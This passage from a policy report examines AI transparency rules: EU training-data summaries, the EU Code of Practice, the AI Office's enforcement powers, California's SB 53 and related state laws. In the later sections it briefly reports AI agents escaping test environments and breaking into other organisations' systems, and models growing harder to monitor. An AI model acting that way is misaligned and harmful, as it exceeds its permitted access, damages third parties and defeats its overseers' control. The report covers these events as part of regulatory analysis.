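By mid-2026, Anthropic had published nothing for Fable 5. Maynard attributed most of the remaining gaps to the 2027 deadline for older models, which can't explain this one because Fable 5 was new. Open Future's explanation, that companies were using the year without enforcement to delay, fits better. Some companies may also have needed the time. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements. But the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, with far less money, had already finished.

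The dates on OpenAI's documents support the same view. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, days before enforcement began. These may not be the dates of first publication, because although both documents are labelled "v1", the researchers had already graded a GPT-5.5 summary dated 26 June. The summary for GPT-5.6 Luna is dated two weeks after the model's release, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). The summary for Astra, from after enforcement began, is dated the day before the model reached the EU market.

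Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the developers. As of 7 August, the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Their later count also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The requests may have prompted these three companies to publish, or the companies may just have been late.

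The rise from 39 summaries to 80 since August overstates the progress, because the number of models without a summary also more than doubled. The share of models for which one was found fell from 66% to 63%. Some of the new summaries weren't due until August 2027, including Microsoft's for Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3, which date from 2023 and 2024. Large developers now publish some summaries, but still not for every model.

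There is less evidence that the summaries got better. The average grade fell after January, but mainly because large developers joined a group of mostly open-source projects. Following one company over time is more informative. Microsoft improved from a D and an F for Phi-4 to a C+ and a C for several newer models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got a C+ for transparency, up from the C its other models received. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ and a D+, including the one for Astra, which OpenAI wrote a month after the AI Office gained the power to fine it.

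## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary code attached to a legal duty

The EU made its training-data template compulsory for every developer, but chose co-regulation for safety testing. Under this approach, the AI Act sets out in general terms what developers must do about risk, and a Code of Practice drafted with industry describes in detail one way to do it. Developers may sign or ignore the code.

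### What the law requires and what the Code adds

The duties began on 2 August 2025. They cover models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

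Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

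The Code supplies much of that detail. A company that signs can rely on it to show compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in some other adequate way that it meets them. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that non-signers compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. It also warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

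The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so it can't fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the Code. But it can take those promises into account when it sets a fine for breaking the Act.

### How the Code changed in drafting

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from September 2024. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts, then the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

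The AI Office ran the process. It also has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so developers were helping to write guidance that their future regulator would use. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the experts while most other participants had far less chance to speak.

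Companies also applied public pressure. In February 2025 Meta called the draft Code's requirements unworkable, and Google objected to its rules on copyright and outside testing. The US government urged the EU to drop the Code. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, but the Commission refused.

Some requirements became weaker during drafting. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss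 of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters also dropped a measure that would have required companies to try to check whether datasets from third parties had been collected in line with website owners' opt-outs.

Other changes were smaller than they look. The safety part went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly because the drafters merged some. The code still requires outside testing, which Google had opposed, but with two exceptions. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified.

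Industry pressure is a likely cause of the weaker provisions, but it's hard to prove for any one of them. The drafters also wanted a shorter text, and rights holders and safety researchers were asking them for a stricter one.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The Code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which a signatory fills in for each model. The form covers the model's size and design, its intended uses, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. It doesn't prescribe any benchmark. The company must keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release.

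The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and requires two documents. One is a safety framework, much like those promised at Seoul but with more precise contents. For the four listed risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached. It must also state what safeguards each tier needs and estimate when its models will reach that tier. The requirement for measurable tiers was a real addition, because most of the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had done badly on measurable thresholds.

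The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works.

The other document is a model report, which the company normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found nothing comparable to either item in the public reports they examined.

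Most of this material goes only to the regulator.

| Document | Who must prepare it | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Signatories of the Transparency chapter | Whatever it requests | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter with systemic-risk models | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
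| Model report | The same signatories | The full report | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | Every provider of a systemic-risk model, under the Act | The full report | Nothing |
| Training-data summary | Every provider, under the Act | The public version | The full summary |

Companies that build on a model can also ask for parts of the documentation form, and a signatory should normally answer within 14 days.

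Under the condition on public summaries, a company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, or argue that publication isn't necessary at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long system cards and frameworks anyway. The Code therefore requires little more public disclosure from the companies that were already most open.

The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

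### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a list of 26 companies that had signed the whole Code. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small European firms. No Chinese developer was on it. (A much longer list, of more than 180 organisations, belongs to another code on labelling AI-generated content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) makes clear.)

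Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

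Google had similar complaints but signed the full Code. It warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. Its decision shows how co-regulation can bring in a reluctant company. The legal duties applied to Google whether or not it signed, and signing gave it a more predictable way to meet them. The Commission also said that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

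### Did the non-signers report differently?

The best public evidence comes from the training-data summaries, which the Act requires whether or not a company has signed the Code. If signing reflected willingness to obey the Act, we would expect Meta and xAI to have done worse on the summaries than the signatories.

The companies that had signed the code did not do better than Meta and xAI. In the AI Accountability Lab's grades, Meta did about as well as Anthropic, and xAI's summaries were slightly more useful than OpenAI's. Neither Meta nor xAI had any summaries missing, while Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM, all signatories, were each missing several. Some of this difference comes from how many models each company releases.

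The top of the ranking also suggests that whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to how well it meets the Act's public reporting duty. Of the six organisations with the best grades, Bria AI, Domyn and Pleias were on the August 2025 list of signatories, and the Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face and OpenLLM France were not. These are small numbers, and the summaries don't cover safety testing.

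The evidence is weaker for safety documents, and the most interesting case is xAI. It signed the safety chapter at the end of July 2025, and in August it published its overdue safety framework and the model card it had not released with Grok 4. The Code may have prompted this, but so may outside criticism of the missing card or the bill that California's legislature was considering.

Meta is harder to judge because it had a public framework before it refused to sign the Code. If its later reports resemble the signatories', the cause could be the Act, competition or plans Meta already had. Comparing Meta's filings to the AI Office with the signatories' filings would settle the matter, but only the AI Office could do that.

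### The AI Office's powers

As with the training-data summary, the AI Office could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

It now has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, matches to articles of the Act:

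- **Requesting documents and information (Article 91).** The European Commission's *Article 91* explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline.
- **Evaluating a model (Article 92).** The office can demand access to a model and test it, or have outside experts do so.
- **Ordering corrective measures (Article 93).** It can tell a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
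- **Fining a provider (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face up to €600 million.

Cornelißen notes that companies can also be fined for giving the AI Office false, incomplete or misleading answers during an investigation, or for refusing it access to a model. Voluntary schemes have no such penalty. The OECD, for example, publishes companies' answers without checking them.

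The Commission usually starts with softer steps. If a company ignores an initial request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before ordering corrective measures, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

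### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's Euractiv interview, published on 26 August, is consistent with that date: she said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared later, on 1 September, when the story spread more widely.

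The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, online and physically, from theft by people or AI systems. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Other questions dealt with copyright and the training-data summary.

More than 30 companies received requests, but reports differ on what the figure covers. Euractiv ties it to the copyright questions. MLex cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had been asked about safety, security and training. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so probably more than 30 companies got requests in total and a smaller number got the safety questions. The Commission has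 not named the companies in either group.

The lack of a request does not show that the regulator was satisfied with a company. Virkkunen said the Commission left some providers out because it was already in close contact with them. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies not in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. This would fit the earlier warning that companies outside the Code should expect more questions, but nobody can check whether it does without the recipients' names.

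Little is known about the replies. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the office now expects providers to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. His firm sells help with such compliance, so he has some interest in stressing the change, but he also had a closer view of the requests than most outsiders.

### From questions to possible investigations

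During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported by 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about these incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. This is some of the clearest evidence that a mandate can add to voluntary disclosure, because the two companies are among the most open developers by most of the measures used so far and the regulator still wanted more. Whether they then provided more is not public.

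*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Commission's questions, citing the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It isn't clear whether these questions were part of the October requests or a further round in November.

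Both companies have replied. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission has not announced any fine, order or formal model evaluation under the Act. (The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, Cornelißen writes.)

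An investigation may depend on whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and, in general, testing a model before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about what this means for agents that escape during a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

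The Code's signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission could cite that promise as evidence of what careful risk assessment looks like. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's reach, so if a court held that the exemption covered the incidents, the companies' signatures would not give the Commission power to fine them.

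### Uniform practice, or rules that industry wrote for itself?

Supporters of the Code can argue that it made industry practice more uniform. Before it, each company chose which risks to cover and what to put in its reports. The Code now requires signatories with systemic-risk models to assess the same four risks, include the same contents in their reports and meet the same deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for both the Code and California's law, so the Code has at least affected how one large developer organises its documents.

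The publicly visible results are much less uniform. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been signatories for more than a year when they released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, but their system cards still counted refusals and attempts differently and used different cyber tiers. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but lets each company decide where to put them, so two companies can both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

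Parts of the text are also still open to interpretation. The Commission's report on risk responsibilities came out in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles because the wording needed clarification. Until then, two signatories could have assigned the roles differently, each believing it was following the same rule.

Critics argue nearly the opposite, that industry wrote its own obligations. They have a point about the basic design, because developers had invented safety frameworks and model reports before the Code, and under it developers still set their own thresholds and run most of their own tests. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to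 check claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

But the companies did not get the Code they wanted. Independent experts drafted it, Meta rejected it and Google signed it despite objections. The requirements to provide sample outputs and to give the regulator an unredacted framework go beyond what companies had generally promised in public. On balance, industry supplied the form of the documents and kept control of the thresholds. The EU made the required contents more demanding and added a regulator that can require answers.

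How much the AI Office can do with developers' reports depends partly on staff. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can read reports and ask questions, but repeating the evaluations of several frontier developers would be much harder. If companies know that, they have less reason to worry that someone will find a weak test.

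Confidentiality makes this difficult to judge from outside. Mistral did not publish the framework it had promised at Seoul, but it signed the whole Code, which obliges it to send the AI Office a framework if it has a systemic-risk model. An outsider who finds nothing on Mistral's website can't tell whether the company has failed again, has no model that needs a framework, or has written a good one that only the regulator has read. Public documents could therefore make the Code look less effective than it is, but confidentiality could also hide poor filings. For instance, OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about some of its agents, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission's spokesman would not say when it had arrived, so the public can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

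## California's frontier AI law: what developers published before and after

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety documents, so outsiders can compare what companies wrote before and after the law. Under the EU's Code, most such documents go only to the regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

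### How the bill got narrower

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

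Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that report, but legislators removed much of the bill's verification to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of models confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

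### What the law requires

A company is a "frontier developer" under the law if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law covers only catastrophic risk and uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyber attack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

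The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), contains these main duties:

| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public |
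| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | The same office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from internal use. But the law doesn't specify the thresholds, the tests or the document's layout. A company that rarely used outside evaluators could cover that topic by saying so.

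The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law made reporting mandatory and did little to standardise it. A system card counts as the report on a new model if it contains the required information, so a developer that already published detailed cards could keep its own format.

Companies may remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

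### Enforceable promises

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer promises to test every new model for biological risks before release and then skips a test, California's attorney general can sue. The same lapse under the Seoul commitments would have had no legal consequence.

The developer still decides what to promise. Suppose company A writes that it will retest its models every three months, while company B writes that it "may" retest them when appropriate. If each retests once in six months, only A has broken the law. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer B's wording, and many frameworks were already vague before the law.

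The law lets a company weaken its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law's penalties are small for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, whereas the EU can fine the same company at least 3%. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the law if they fail to do so. For a large developer, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the money.

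The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A developer would not have to report losing control of a model if nobody was hurt and the damage was less than catastrophic, unless the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. This gap became important in July 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

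### Who is covered?

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the heavier duties apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold. CSIS, using estimates from Epoch AI as of May 2026, counts three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three came out before Newsom signed the law, so if Epoch AI's estimates are right, Brookings was wrong that no model had reached the threshold.

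The CSIS count includes no Anthropic model, yet Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the law. The estimates behind the count may be too low, or Anthropic may have been training a larger model. xAI is not on Brookings' list but is very likely a large developer, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

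### Seven developers before and after

All seven companies in the table below had published a safety framework before Newsom signed the law, so the law could not increase the number of them that had one. The legislature noted in its findings that publishing a framework was already standard practice among major developers, but it judged that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

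The frameworks' contents offer more to compare. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that five of the seven developers published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The website TensorFeed dates a second OpenAI framework, written for legal compliance, to May 2026.

| Developer | Framework before the law | Reports on new models before the law | Published after Newsom signed |
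|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2023 | Detailed system cards | Separate compliance framework in December 2025, with new cyber tiers |
| OpenAI | Since 2023 | System cards for most major models, but none for GPT-4.1 | Fuller framework documents, including a separate one for compliance |
| Google | Since 2024 | Model cards, sometimes weeks late | Fuller framework |
| Meta | Since early 2025 | Model cards, with some biological risk tests | Fuller framework |
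| xAI | Draft in early 2025, final version in August | None at Grok 4's release; a card followed in August | Fuller framework |
| Microsoft | Since early 2025 | No credit for reporting safety evaluations in the White House scoring | Not among the five |
| Amazon | Since early 2025 | Credit for reporting safety evaluations in the same scoring | Not among the five |

The last two rows are weak evidence. The institute's finding doesn't mention Microsoft or Amazon, which doesn't mean they changed nothing.

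Before SB 53, companies published frameworks more reliably than model reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 requires the report by the day of release, so a delay like Google's would now break the law if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's decision might still be legal, because the law doesn't require reports on models below that threshold, however widely people use them.

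I expect the law to change laggards most in when they publish model reports, but the institute's finding covers frameworks, not the timing of those reports.

### Anthropic and the two-document approach

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

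Anthropic also had some influence on what the law requires. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, although Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law. It had separately proposed a federal law that would require a published framework, a system card with each new model and protection for whistleblowers, all of which SB 53 contains. But one of SB 53's ten topics is protecting model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal.

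Either California's law or the EU's Code could explain the cyber tiers, which are the main new content in the compliance framework. The risks listed in Anthropic's announcement are cyber attacks, the four kinds of weapon in California's definition, and AI sabotage and loss of control. This list closely matches California's and omits harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code also requires companies to assess. California's law therefore probably did more than the Code to shape the first version.

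California's law probably doesn't explain Google DeepMind's changes. The third version of the company's framework, published on 22 September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The law doesn't mention that risk, and Newsom hadn't signed it yet. Google had signed the EU's Code about seven weeks earlier, which makes the Code a better explanation, although Google DeepMind may also have been studying manipulation for its own reasons.

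Anthropic argues that the law's main benefit is that companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition increases. This is true of Anthropic's compliance framework, because the company would have to publish and justify any material change, but not of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic says may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic dropped cyber attacks from that policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse a change in the same version of the policy.

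A company with two documents can therefore keep its binding promises modest and put more ambitious ones in the policy it is free to change. The arrangement also has a legitimate use, since a company might hesitate to announce an experimental safety measure if failing to carry it out perfectly could lead to a lawsuit.

### Did the law move the laggards?

xAI improved its documents, but the timing makes it hard to credit California. Its final framework and the Grok 4 model card came out the month before Newsom signed the law, and just after xAI had signed the safety part of the EU's Code. xAI had taken no public position on SB 53, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). California's law is a more plausible cause of the fuller version that followed, but by then the EU was also about to start enforcing its rules.

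Meta provides more persuasive evidence that legal duties in general change what developers do. It lobbied against SB 1047, opposed New York's AI safety bill through several industry groups, and argued that federal law should override state rules. It also refused to sign the EU's Code and never answered the OECD's questionnaire. A company with that record seems unlikely to have expanded its framework just because regulators wanted it to. But California's law and the EU's AI Act again applied at the same time, and the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

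Better models could also explain some of the changes. A company whose model can now find thousands of software flaws has more risks to write about, even without a new law.

The Future of Life Institute describes the new frameworks as having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can make decisions. SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to all three but sets no minimum standards. The frameworks became more complete, as one would expect from a law that lists topics, but stayed weak where the law sets no standard.

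### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. By then the bill had become much more like California's law. According to CSIS, the final version uses California's thresholds for computing power, revenue and deaths (50). New York also dropped the compulsory outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier versions had included.

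Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Like California's, it requires safety frameworks and reports on new models, but it also requires the independent audits that California had removed. Developers must hire an auditor every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

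| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | Developer describes any it uses | Developer describes any it uses | Independent audit every year |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
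| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The same companies, campaign groups and academics took part in many of the debates in the states and the EU, often at the same time, so CSIS doesn't think the states and the EU simply copied one another. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California expert report and was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU's Code. The 10^26 threshold came from Biden's executive order and survived the order's revocation.

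A company can probably write one framework for all three states. It could also use New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere, to avoid having to work out which state's deadline applied. Illinois's audits may affect readers in other states too, because any problem an auditor found in the shared framework would also be in the document Californians read.

The three states' laws are similar, but none prescribes a template, so seven companies can comply with all three while each organises its framework and scores biological tests differently. The laws' similarity helps companies with compliance costs more than it helps readers compare the companies.

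Each state receives its own confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state with few AI specialists could then learn from incidents reported elsewhere.

### Is transparency enough?

The American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, thinks California chose the right place to start. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so governments should begin by requiring transparency and holding developers to their safety commitments. As with MMLU, this is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but it doesn't explain why nobody should check that a company ran the tests it promised.

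In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, published *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which described SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that would generate evidence. A longer Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Singer as lead writer, followed in November 2026. It describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too soon or leave people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to help by giving them better information for later laws.

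How much the law helps depends on decisions the state still has to make. Ziosi and her co-authors highlight three: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. They also want stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reporting. They know the law well, and some of them have moved to organisations involved with it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert group, is at Anthropic.

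Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance and "partial" on security and transparency. Its standard is demanding, and it even marks the law down for not checking that readers understand the disclosures. But it is correct on the more basic points that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator.

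I think the critics are right about verification under SB 53 as written. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law doesn't let it test a model or order a company to hand over evaluation data. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, and other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until 2027, so during the law's first year the public had to judge companies mainly by what they wrote about themselves.

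California started to add checks in 2026, when it passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to develop standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois does, but they could help to supply qualified people if California adopts that requirement.

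Newsom now wants to go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The bill he vetoed in 2024 included both outside audits and the ability to shut models down. As recently as June, at the end of the period CSIS studied, shutdown requirements seemed to have little support, but a series of incidents followed in which models escaped their test environments.

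California legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight on the first day of their new session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft federal bill could block some of them by overriding state laws on model development for three years. If California adopts Newsom's recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for every developer, and a company could no longer comply just by following a weak framework it had written itself.

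## OpenAI under California's law: two frameworks, disputed compliance and an incident outside the rules

SB 53 requires each large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so disputes about compliance quickly become disputes about what the framework means. OpenAI has had two such disputes in the law's first year, both with the Midas Project, the group that criticised companies' record on the Seoul commitments. No court or regulator has announced a finding in either.

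### Similar levels, different promises

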